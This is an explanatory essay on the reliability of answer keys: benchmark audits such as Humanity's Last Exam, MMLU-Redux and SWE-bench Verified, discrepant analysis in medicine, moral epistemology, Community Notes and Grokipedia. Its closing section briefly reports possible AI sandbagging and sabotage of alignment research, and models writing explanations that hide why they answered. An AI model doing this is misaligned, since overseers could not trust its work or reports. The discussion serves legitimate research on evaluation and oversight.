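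Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* gives 65% as the experts' accuracy on Diamond, but that figure comes from the wider collection. Experts' accuracy on Diamond itself would be a poor guide to how hard they find the subject, since its questions were chosen partly because experts got them right.

### Questions written to defeat models

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam from 2,500 questions written by nearly 1,000 contributors, who competed for a share of $500,000 in prizes. The organisers first gave each question to several leading AI models and rejected it if the models could answer it. Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave feedback, and organisers and expert reviewers made the final choice. According to Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) in *Humanity's Last Exam*, reviewers didn't have to verify a question writer's full reasoning if that would take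 more than five minutes, even though the questions were meant to be at the edge of human knowledge.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit titled *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam Chemistry/biology Answers are Likely Wrong*. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*, reports that an AI agent and independent experts compared 321 answers with published research. Papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, and the other 20% depended on interpretation.

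One question that FutureHouse criticised asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the key gives oganesson as the answer. Physicists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, each lasting about a millisecond, and theory suggests that it would be a solid at room temperature. Most chemists would call this a trick answer, and arguably a wrong one. But published work that contradicts a key doesn't prove the key wrong. An auditor who checked keys against the literature in 1980 would have rejected one that gave bacteria as a cause of ulcers.

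Phan and colleagues revised their paper in response, estimating that experts disagree with the key on 15.4% of the public questions and on 18% of a sample from biology, chemistry and health. If one dissenting expert makes a question disputed, the 18% becomes 25%, which is close to FutureHouse's figure. Much of the gap between the two audits may therefore come from how they counted dissent rather than from what the experts thought.

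Physics seems to have similar problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from the exam, 16 of which had answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One question about metal fatigue requires the solver to assume a maximum number of load cycles. The key uses ten million, but one million is equally standard, so a model that uses one million will lose the mark even if its reasoning is sound.

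*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit and covers all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The reviewers accepted 668 questions as they stood, repaired 1,143 and left 689 undecided. The 73% that they repaired or left undecided is not the share with wrong keys, because a question could need repair only for a poor explanation by the question writer, and the reviewers accepted a question only if they had positive evidence that it was sound.

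The effect on scores gives a better estimate. On text-only questions where the repair changed the wording or the answer, GPT-5.2's score rose by 38 points, from 14% to 52%. On all text-only questions, it rose by 10 points. If its score on unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up about 10/38, or 26%, of all text-only questions. The same calculation for Gemini 3 Pro also gives 26%. Some of the changes fixed notation or unclear wording, so the share with a wrong answer is probably smaller.

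Some errors were easy to confirm. One key gave the wrong part of the brainstem as the site of damage causing complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements. Reviewers found that a formula in a maths question was wrong by working out small cases. But in engineering and the humanities, they couldn't decide whether the key was right for roughly two thirds to three quarters of the questions that hadn't passed the first check.

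The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes it as 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions, with a language model checking whether each answer matches the key. This refined set should contain fewer mistakes, but counting those that remain would take another audit.

### How filtering collects wrong keys

Keeping only the questions that a model fails can produce error rates this high even when the question writers are careful. Suppose they write 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the organisers keep only those on which the model's answer is marked wrong. If the model answers 80% of the questions correctly, it will be marked wrong on 190 of the 950 questions with right keys. If it never gives the author's wrong answer, it will also be marked wrong on all 50 questions with wrong keys, including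 those it answered correctly. Of the 240 questions kept, 50 have wrong keys, so the error rate rises from 5% to 21%.

In general, if *w* is the share of wrong keys and *a* is the model's accuracy, the share after filtering is

w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − a)).

A better model increases the share of surviving questions that have wrong keys. If the model is right 95% of the time, more than half of the survivors will have wrong keys. If it is right only 20% of the time, the share rises from 5% to about 6%. The share is lower when the model repeats some of the author's errors, because those questions drop out. If that happened on 20 of the 50 questions with wrong keys, wrong keys would make up 30 of the 220 survivors, or 14%.

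Humanity's Last Exam drew about 70,000 attempts to write questions that would stump the models, and about 13,000 questions succeeded and went on to human review. If just 3% of the attempts had wrong keys and nearly all of those stumped the models, they would have made up about 16% of the 13,000. This is only a rough illustration, since question writers could revise a question and try again, and reviewers later rejected most of the 13,000. But an honest and fairly careful group of question writers could easily have produced the error rates that the auditors found. The prizes also rewarded questions that models failed, and the easiest way to write such a question is to give it a wrong key.

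MMLU, an older benchmark made without this filter, consists mostly of multiple-choice questions from existing exams and practice tests in 57 subjects. In 2024, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues rechecked a sample of the questions by hand and released the result as MMLU-Redux. They estimated that 6.5% of MMLU's questions contained an error, but found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. At the overall error rate, if a model gets 90% of the sound questions right and never matches a faulty key, faulty questions will account for about 41% of its apparent failures.

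The same thing happens with programming tests, where automatic tests serve as the key. In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that human developers had screened. In February 2026 it said that the benchmark had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. It had also audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found that at least 59% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests, for example, required a particular way of writing the program that wasn't specified in the problem. The audit found faults in about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, and there are perhaps more among those OpenAI didn't check. The rate across the whole benchmark is probably lower than 59%, because OpenAI audited the problems most likely to be faulty.

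### When a model helps to repair the key

If faulty questions are more common among those a model gets wrong, it seems sensible to look for them there. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, did this with three exams. The researchers flagged every multiple-choice question on which at most one model agreed with the key, then checked the flagged questions against the original exam materials. They found and corrected two wrong keys in a high-school exam.

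This method of finding mistakes takes little effort, and both corrections may well be right. But if two models had given the same wrong answer as the key, nobody would have flagged the question.

Suppose that, on the same 1,000 questions, the model is right on 760 of the 950 with right keys. Of the 50 with wrong keys, it answers 30 correctly and makes the author's mistake on the other 20. Its true score is 79.0%, but the faulty key gives it 78.0%. Reviewers who make no mistakes then check the 220 questions on which the model and the key disagree, and correct the 30 wrong keys among them. The model's score rises to 81.0%, so it is now two points too high instead of one point too low. The key now has only 20 errors, but the model shares all of them, so a rival model that answers those questions correctly will lose two points.

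A review like this can only raise the model's score or leave it unchanged, because reviewers recheck only the questions where the model's answers were marked wrong.

Medical laboratories argued about the same problem in the 1990s. The standard test for chlamydia was culture, which means growing the bacteria from a patient's sample, and it missed many infections. New tests detected bacterial DNA. When a new test was positive and culture was negative, either could be wrong, so laboratories ran a third test on the samples where the two disagreed and revised the results, a method called discrepant analysis.

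Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are infected, and culture finds 70 of them with no false alarms. The new test finds 80% of infections, whether or not culture found them, and gives 18 false alarms. The third test is perfect. These are the results before and after the revision:

| | Compared with culture | After discrepant analysis | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections found by the new test | 80% (56 of 70) | 85% (80 of 94) | 80% (80 of 100) |
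| Healthy patients it wrongly flags | 4.5% (42 of 930) | 2.0% (18 of 906) | 2.0% (18 of 900) |

In 1996 Alula Hadgu, a statistician at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, criticized the method in *The Lancet*. Hadgu mainly objected that the new test's own results determined which samples were retested, which biased the estimates in its favour. In the example, both tests missed six infected patients, so nobody retested them and they counted as healthy. The bias can be worse if the third test also looks for DNA, because it may repeat the new test's false positives.

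Supporters of discrepant analysis replied that culture was too poor a standard to use uncorrected, and they had a point. In this example, the method corrects the estimated false-alarm rate, which was more than double the true rate when culture was the standard. But it distorts the other estimate, which was already right, and someone who sees only the revised results can't tell.

The simplest remedy is to run the third test on everyone. If that costs too much, laboratories can also run it on a random sample of the patients whose first two results agree, to estimate how many errors remain. The sample may need to be large. In the example, a random 148 of the 888 patients who tested negative on both tests would include only one of the six missed infections on average. In 1999 the statisticians Todd Alonzo and Margaret Pepe proposed defining infection by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the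 new test. A laboratory could, for instance, run the third test on every patient with a negative culture. In its 2007 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration advises test makers against using discrepant analysis to revise their estimates of accuracy.

Benchmark makers could use the same remedies. Reviewers could recheck a random sample of the questions on which the model agrees with the key, without seeing the model's answers. Using one model to find errors and testing a different one helps less than it might seem, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

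Zhai and colleagues had experts screen every question in Humanity's Last Exam, not just the ones that models failed, which avoided the crudest version of the problem. They also say that agreement among models doesn't prove that an answer is correct. But models attempted each question eight times, extreme disagreement with the key could trigger another review, and models also proposed repairs, so the experts who made the final decisions weren't working independently of the models.

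The large rise in scores can't show that the repairs were right, because scores would also rise if the repairs had moved the key towards the answers models usually give. One of the changed questions concerns a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each token. The question is how often the second model will accept a token if both models are the same. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because the hardware does the two calculations slightly differently. The revised answer is exactly 100%, which is right in theory. An engineer who had run the test might well prefer the original answer, and might have written the question because models give the textbook one.

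I don't think this sort of thing explains most of the gains, since the corrections in anatomy and maths are plainly improvements. There is also no sign that the researchers, who work at Alibaba, favoured the company's own model, Qwen3-Max. Its gain on the changed questions was 34 points, the same as the average for the seven models tested.

### Keys made by vote

Some benchmarks, like Kohli's sentence pairs, take their keys from votes. More voters would make the majorities more stable, but wouldn't settle what some of the pairs mean. For example, "Some of the guests left early" doesn't logically imply "Not all of the guests left early", because "some" is true even if everyone left, but in ordinary conversation it usually does imply that. If 55 people read the pair one way and 45 the other, the key will mark a good reading as wrong.

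Kohli also calculated an effective number of votes for people and got between 4.0 and 5.8, compared with just over two for the nine models. People's judgements probably are more varied, but the comparison favours people because their own majority answer was the key, so any error that most of them made was counted as correct.

A model can score higher than the rate at which experts agree with each other, though researchers often treat that rate as the maximum. As a simple case, suppose two experts are equally accurate, make their mistakes independently, and agree on 80% of yes-or-no questions, which is about the rate for MT-Bench. If they are usually right, each must be right about 89% of the time, so that both are right on 79% of questions and both are wrong on 1%. A perfect model marked against one expert's answers would score 89%, compared with 80% for the other expert. It would score about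 96% against the majority answer of three such experts.

If the experts' mistakes aren't independent, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the key is right. Two experts who learned from the same faulty textbook might agree on every question and both be wrong on a fifth of them. A perfect model would then score 80%, and a model that had learned from the textbook would score 100%. So a developer should probably worry more about a model that scores higher than a perfect respondent than about one that scores slightly lower, but the developer can't work out what a perfect respondent would score from the agreement rate alone.

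Another option is to keep the spread of answers instead of choosing one. Suppose 60 of 100 people say "yes" to a question. A model that gives "yes" a 60% chance and one that gives it 95% both match the majority key. Averaged over all 100 answers, the first model's Brier score is 0.24 and the second's is 0.36. Lower is better, so the second model is penalized for its overconfidence.

Scoring a model on how closely it matches the spread of people's answers works well when we want to know that spread, as with the guests who left early. It works poorly for specialised questions with a settled answer, because the spread then includes people's mistakes. In 1980 it would have rewarded a model for being nearly certain that acid causes ulcers, and penalised one that considered bacteria a serious possibility.

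There is a good case for storing the individual answers next to the key. An auditor who sees that 45 of 100 people answered "no" to a question keyed "yes" will know to check it early. Anyone with the individual answers can work out the majority, but nobody can recover the 45 dissenting answers from the key alone.

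## Questions with no agreed check

Suppose 60 of 100 philosophers think it is wrong to kill animals for food. Nobody can run a trial or wait for an event to find out whether they are right. What we can conclude from the split depends on what makes a moral answer right, and philosophers disagree about that too.

Political disputes usually mix such questions with ones that people can check. Economists can study whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, but not how much a lost job matters compared with better pay for those who keep theirs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, arguments about a law typically combine claims about its consequences, its justice, the community's values and what is practical. An examiner could mark the claims about consequences even without an answer key for the rest.

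### When agreement makes an answer right

Driving on the left is correct in Britain because everyone there has settled on it. For conventions like this one and the meaning of *pluie*, a survey of the people who follow them is a good enough answer key.

Even a convention can depend on facts that no vote could change. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce discusses the rule for adding forces by laying arrows end to end. Calling this "adding" is a convention, but physicists adopted the rule because it gives the acceleration that a body actually undergoes.

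If morality is also a convention, whatever a society accepts is right for that society, and a survey supplies the answer key. One objection is that the first people to oppose slavery in a society that accepted it would have been wrong by definition, and become right only by persuading a majority. A conventionalist can reply that they appealed to something their neighbours already accepted, such as a religious teaching that all people have equal worth. But then a survey about slavery would have given the wrong key, and in a society without such a teaching the reformers would have had nothing to appeal to.

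A subtler view compares moral qualities with colours. John Locke thought of colours as powers to produce sensations in us, and Francis Hutcheson thought of moral approval in the same way. On this view, a tomato is red because it looks red to people with normal eyesight in good light. Those people can't all be wrong about its colour, though a crowd in a dim room can. Philosophers call such qualities response-dependent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* describes Crispin Wright's version, in which the judgements of a suitable person determine the facts. Kawall explains that ideal observer theories apply the same idea to morality. In Roderick Firth's 1952 theory, roughly, an act is wrong if a fully informed and impartial observer would disapprove of it.

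To make a key on this view, we would have to choose suitable respondents before counting their answers. We can choose them with an eye test for questions about colour, but for moral questions we would have to decide who counts as impartial, which is part of the dispute. For example, we would have to decide whether a farmer or a vegetarian is more biased about eating meat.

One objection is that cruelty would still be wrong if a drug made everyone enjoy watching it. *Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* addresses this by proposing that moral properties are "response-enabled". Roughly, our feelings let us pick out what is wrong, but it would stay wrong if our feelings changed. Similarly, people learned to recognise water partly by its taste, but it would still be water if it tasted different to us.

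David Enoch makes another objection in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. If our responses make things right or wrong, it isn't clear why an informed person's responses should count for more than the ones we actually have. Defenders of the theory can't say that informed people are better at detecting an independent fact, because they deny that there is one. Some, such as David Sobel, reply that an uninformed response often isn't a response to the thing itself. Someone who reaches for a glass of petrol, thinking it is water, doesn't want to drink petrol. This is a good reason to inform people before polling them, but they may still disagree afterwards.

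### Where inquiry or discussion would end

Peirce defined truth as "the opinion which is fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". His example was the speed of light. One astronomer might measure it from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons and another from the transits of Venus, while physicists use apparatus on the ground. Their results may differ at first, but they move towards a single value as the methods improve, whatever the investigators expected.

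Under this definition, the answer key would be the opinion at the end of inquiry, which nobody has yet. Today's consensus doesn't qualify, because Peirce accepted that people might all believe something arbitrary for as long as the human race lasts, and that it still wouldn't be true.

Some questions also seem impossible to answer through any inquiry, such as how many sentences Jane Austen wrote on a particular day. Peirce raised this objection himself, using the examples of forgotten events and gems at the bottom of the sea. He replied that we can't name a question that would stay unanswered after a million years of research, and pointed out that people had recently learned what stars are made of. That is a good reason not to give up early, but starlight was still arriving to be studied, whereas the evidence about Austen may no longer exist. Moral questions are difficult for a different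 reason. Light itself made the measurements of its speed converge, and it isn't obvious what would do the same for opinions about eating meat.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas asked what people would agree on in a discussion where nobody with something relevant to contribute was excluded, everyone had an equal voice, they spoke honestly and without deceiving themselves, and nobody coerced them. At first he seems to have defined truth in general as what such a discussion would agree on. He soon saw problems with this definition and never allowed his main essay on it to appear in English. Ueda (2020), in *Kantian Pragmatism and the Habermasian Anti-Deflationist Account of Truth*, explains his later view that truth goes beyond any justification, because even the best-supported claim can turn out to be wrong. For example, a perfectly fair medical conference in 1980 could have wrongly agreed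 that acid causes ulcers.

Habermas kept the definition for moral rightness. A moral rule is valid if everyone affected could freely accept the consequences of people generally following it. He also thought that a person can't work this out alone, so the people affected have to hold a real discussion. A poll can't replace that discussion because it records what people think before they have heard each other's reasons. The question about killing animals poses a further difficulty because those most affected can't take part.

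Critics object that no real discussion meets these conditions, and that nobody could prove it if one did. Habermas replies that the conditions still help us find faults. If we learn that the organisers left out a group or hid an argument, we have a reason to distrust the result. Like Corrada-Emmanuel's method, this can reveal a problem but can't confirm that an answer is correct.

### A fact that no vote settles, or no fact

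A moral realist would say that Habermas has things backwards, and that slavery's being wrong is the reason people in a fair discussion would agree that it is. On this view a correct key exists, and a vote is only evidence of what it contains. Agreement among 60 of 100 philosophers would be good evidence if they were competent and had reached their views in sufficiently different ways, which are roughly the conditions that Condorcet and Miller set for trusting other kinds of majority.

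It is hard to find out whether moral experts are competent because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* points out, we don't seem to perceive moral truths the way we see a computer screen. Some evidence also weighs against relying on expertise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that professional philosophers' moral judgements changed with the order and wording of the cases, and that neither reflection nor familiarity with the topic reduced the effect.

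Realists can answer that we don't perceive numbers either, yet we know there is no largest prime. Mathematicians have a proof of that, but some moral claims, such as that torturing a child for fun is wrong, seem more certain than any theory that would cast doubt on them. Using these claims as calibration questions would hardly help us choose between two people who disagree about eating meat, because nearly everyone gets them right. Questions that people once disputed, such as whether slavery is wrong, have the same weakness, because respondents today learned the answer as children.

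Other philosophers think there are no moral facts to find. Some believe that calling an act wrong expresses an attitude, a little like booing it. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that moral claims do try to state facts, but that no such facts exist. If the first group is right, the key should leave moral questions blank, and a survey of people's attitudes leaves nothing out. If Mackie is right, the key should mark both "killing animals for food is wrong" and "torturing a child for fun is wrong" as false.

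Many people find that last result harder to accept than anything a realist believes. They also object that someone who stops supporting slavery seems to have corrected a mistake, not just changed their tastes. Simon Blackburn, who holds a version of the attitude view, replies that we can call our old attitude mistaken by the standards we have now, and that this is all anyone means by calling it mistaken. We can also criticise attitudes that depend on false beliefs. For example, whether fish feel pain is a question for biologists, and someone who eats fish only because they think fish feel nothing may have to change their mind about eating them.

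### Making judgements and principles fit

Most moral philosophers work without settling any of this, and they usually follow a method that John Rawls named reflective equilibrium. It starts from considered judgements, those we make when we are calm and well informed and have nothing to gain. We look for principles that would explain these judgements. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, we revise whichever seems less convincing, and we repeat this until the principles and judgements fit.

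Suppose I believe that killing a pig for food is acceptable and that killing a baby never is. I might explain the difference with the principle that killing is wrong only when the victim can make plans for the future. But a newborn baby can't make plans, and some animals may be able to. I could give up the principle, try one based on species, or change my mind about the pig. If I choose species, I have to consider whether it would be acceptable to eat an intelligent alien. In the wide version of the method, I also compare rival principles and the best arguments for each, along with relevant theories from psychology, biology and other fields.

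In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun model the procedure formally, with a set of commitments and a theory meant to systematise them. They wanted to answer critics who doubt that it is a definite method.

The more serious doubt is that a set of beliefs can fit together perfectly and still be false. Richard Brandt objected that nobody had given a reason to think that our confidence in a moral belief makes it credible. Someone firmly committed to killing people at random could follow every step of the method for making beliefs fit together and end up with a coherent theory that endorses it. Defenders of the method reply that a committed creationist could also follow the outward steps of science, and we wouldn't blame science for the result. The comparison only partly helps, because a creationist has to ignore fossils that other people can dig up, and it is hard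 to name any similar evidence that the believer in random killing has to ignore.

Norman Daniels tried to make the fit harder to achieve by requiring background theories to have some support of their own. I can't use my belief that nobody is responsible for their choices to support a principle of helping the poor if I hold that belief only because I already think nobody should be very badly off. This requirement rules out some circular arguments, much as a rule against copying would rule out some agreement among voters, but it can't exclude a prejudice that affects both beliefs separately.

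Two careful people can also reach different results. T. M. Scanlon suggests going back to where they diverged and asking whether either made a worse decision there, but sometimes neither did. Rawls accepted that even one person might reach more than one equilibrium, and described the method as "a kind of psychology" that doesn't assume objective moral truths. Used as an answer key, a finished equilibrium records what a person can accept after much thought. Whether it also records a truth depends on who is right in the dispute between realists and their critics.

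### Notes that opposing camps accept

Community Notes, on the social network X, is the best-known attempt to find answers that opposing sides can accept. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and rate one another's notes as helpful or not. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the system's original name, describe how it decides which notes the public sees. It predicts the rating that rater *u* will give note *n* as

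r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ,

where a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The first two terms allow for how generous raters are in general and how generous this rater is. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which a program works out from the ratings alone. If both are on the same side, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. That leaves iₙ, which measures how helpful people find the note after allowing for viewpoint. X publishes the note if iₙ is at least 0.40.

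The program finds the numbers that best fit the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on iₙ is five times as heavy as the one on fₙ, so the program uses viewpoint to account for ratings where it can.

Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 10 have a viewpoint of −1, all are equally generous, and μ is 0.2. Note A is helpful to 95% of the larger camp and 5% of the smaller one, and note B is helpful to 70% of the larger camp and 60% of the smaller one. If we ignore the penalties, iₙ is the average of the two camps' rates minus μ, which is 0.30 for A and 0.45 for B, so X publishes only B. The system's previous rule, which required 84% of all ratings to be helpful, would have published A, with 86%, and rejected B, with 69%.

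Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes on Twitter users. In one survey, people who saw a note chosen by this kind of method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the old rule, the reduction was 22%. In a later survey, notes chosen by the new method reduced agreement by about 26%, and 64% of people found them helpful. The researchers call such notes "objectively informative", but these results measure how convincing and acceptable the notes were. A persuasive false note on a true post would also reduce agreement with the post.

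Direct measurements of accuracy are rarer. In 2024 Matthew Allen and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* that 97.5% of a sample of 205 notes about Covid vaccines were entirely accurate. This impressive result fits earlier research, cited by Wojcik and colleagues, in which small, politically balanced groups of laypeople predicted fact-checkers' majority verdicts on headlines. But most claims about vaccines are specialised questions that note writers can look up in published trials, so the sample doesn't show how well the system would do where there is nothing to look up. It also leaves out accurate notes that X never published because only one camp liked them.

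X's note system has a better claim to be fair, since neither camp can publish a note without some support from the other. But *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that X still uses a single number for each viewpoint. If that number mostly reflects American party politics, the system may do little to protect a religious minority that both parties misunderstand.

X also audits its volunteers by their agreement with the result. In September 2022, it began requiring contributors to have a good record of matching final outcomes before they could write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters in the smaller camp fell from 41.6% to 36.2% after the change. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after, the correlation between shared viewpoint and a helpful rating fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The researchers think that raters in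 the minority had started to guess what the majority would decide, as UMA's voters have a reason to do. A before-and-after comparison can't exclude other explanations, such as a change in the notes themselves.

The researchers propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings are predictable once the model has allowed for viewpoint and generosity, even if those raters usually dissent. This would stop penalizing raters for disagreeing. But a rater who always makes the same mistake is also predictable. The researchers also tested their method by how well it predicted other ratings, not by whether the notes were true.

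### An encyclopedia written by a model

In June 2025 Elon Musk proposed producing an answer key without asking a crowd. His company xAI would use its language model Grok to rewrite all human knowledge, adding what was missing and deleting errors, and then retrain the model on the result. He argued that models learn too much rubbish from uncorrected text. In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok. Musk said its goal was the whole truth and nothing but the truth, though he accepted that it would never be perfect.

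A model can remove some errors. If an article gives two dates of birth for the same person, a model with access to the records can check which is right. But deleting whatever the model rates as implausible is dangerous, because retraining would then be circular, with the model learning from its own judgments. A model trained on the medical literature of 1984 might well have deleted Barry Marshall's early reports on bacteria and ulcers, and its successor could not have learned from them.

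*What did Elon change?* (2025) compares Grokipedia's sources with Wikipedia's, using a list on which Wikipedia's editors rate publications that they often discuss. Sources rated "generally reliable" make up 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations and 7.7% of Grokipedia's, while "generally unreliable" ones make up 2.9% and 5.4% respectively. Blacklisted sources are rare in both, but 11.7% of the Grokipedia articles that don't carry Wikipedia's type of licence cite at least one, compared with 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia articles.

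*Epistemic Substitution* (2025) instead sorts Wikipedia's and Grokipedia's sources by type. News and academic publications account for 70.1% of Wikipedia's citations and, on the paper's figures, about 41% of Grokipedia's. Grokipedia relies more on companies, governments, reference works and advocacy.

These are good reasons to be careful with Grokipedia, but they don't measure its accuracy. The reliability ratings are a consensus among Wikipedia's editors, and Musk, who accuses Wikipedia of political bias, could say that Grokipedia departs from them on purpose. A government website may also be a better source for a population figure than a newspaper. To find out which encyclopedia is more often right, someone would have to check a random sample of statements from each against original records. Contested questions have no such records, and Grokipedia's verdict on them shows only what one model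 accepts. Unlike Community Notes, Grokipedia doesn't require agreement between people who often disagree.

### Research that nobody can easily mark

The same shortage of checks affects plans to let AI systems do research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that people can safely hand over research on making AI systems behave as intended only if they can tell good work from bad. That is easier when an experiment or a formal proof can show that an idea fails. For instance, researchers can train a model to misbehave and see whether a new monitoring method catches it. It is harder for what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, which he treats as broader than philosophy and which includes arguments about whether a much more capable model would still obey its instructions.

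Carlsmith proposes automating the checkable research first and doing a huge amount of it. Some of that work would test ways of supervising models and looking inside them, and whether good behaviour carries over to new tasks. People could then use the results to decide how far to trust models with conceptual research. The plan avoids Roxanne's mistake, because the experiments could go badly. But the last step still depends, as calibration questions do, on reliability carrying over to what we can't check. Carlsmith gives particular attention to the possibility that it wouldn't carry over because a model deliberately does worse work or sabotages it.

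A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that ordinary science needs conceptual work too. The critic had found very different numbers for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers. If the studies had measured different things, averaging the numbers or collecting more wouldn't help, and someone would have to recognize the difference by reasoning about the studies. Regnault's thermometer readings support the critic's point, since they were useful only because he had thought hard about what they could show. Another worry in that discussion is that even if we can check every insight a model offers, we may not know how many it misses.

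When we can't check a conclusion, we can still examine how someone reached it. In 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, of the research organisation Ought, proposed training AI systems by judging each step of their reasoning instead of the outcome. They hoped this would help with questions such as long-range forecasts, where the outcome arrives too late to be useful.

Marking the individual steps of an argument has worked in mathematics. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to mark steps in solutions to competition problems, then trained a model to score solutions from those marks. When this model chose among many attempts at each problem, it picked a right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a model trained only on whether final answers were right and 69.6% for majority voting. But mathematical steps are unusually easy to mark. In an argument about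 eating meat, one step might be that an animal with no plans for the future loses little by dying, and people disagree about that as much as they do about the conclusion.

A model's written steps may also not be the real reason for its answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models a series of examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern.

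Examining how a model judges arguments can still expose some faults without an answer key. An examiner can give the model an argument for a tax cut attributed to one party, then the same argument attributed to the other. If the model calls the first version strong and the second weak, it is treating the parties unequally, whatever the right tax policy is. A model that gives both versions the same mark passes this test of fairness, though the mark may still be wrong.
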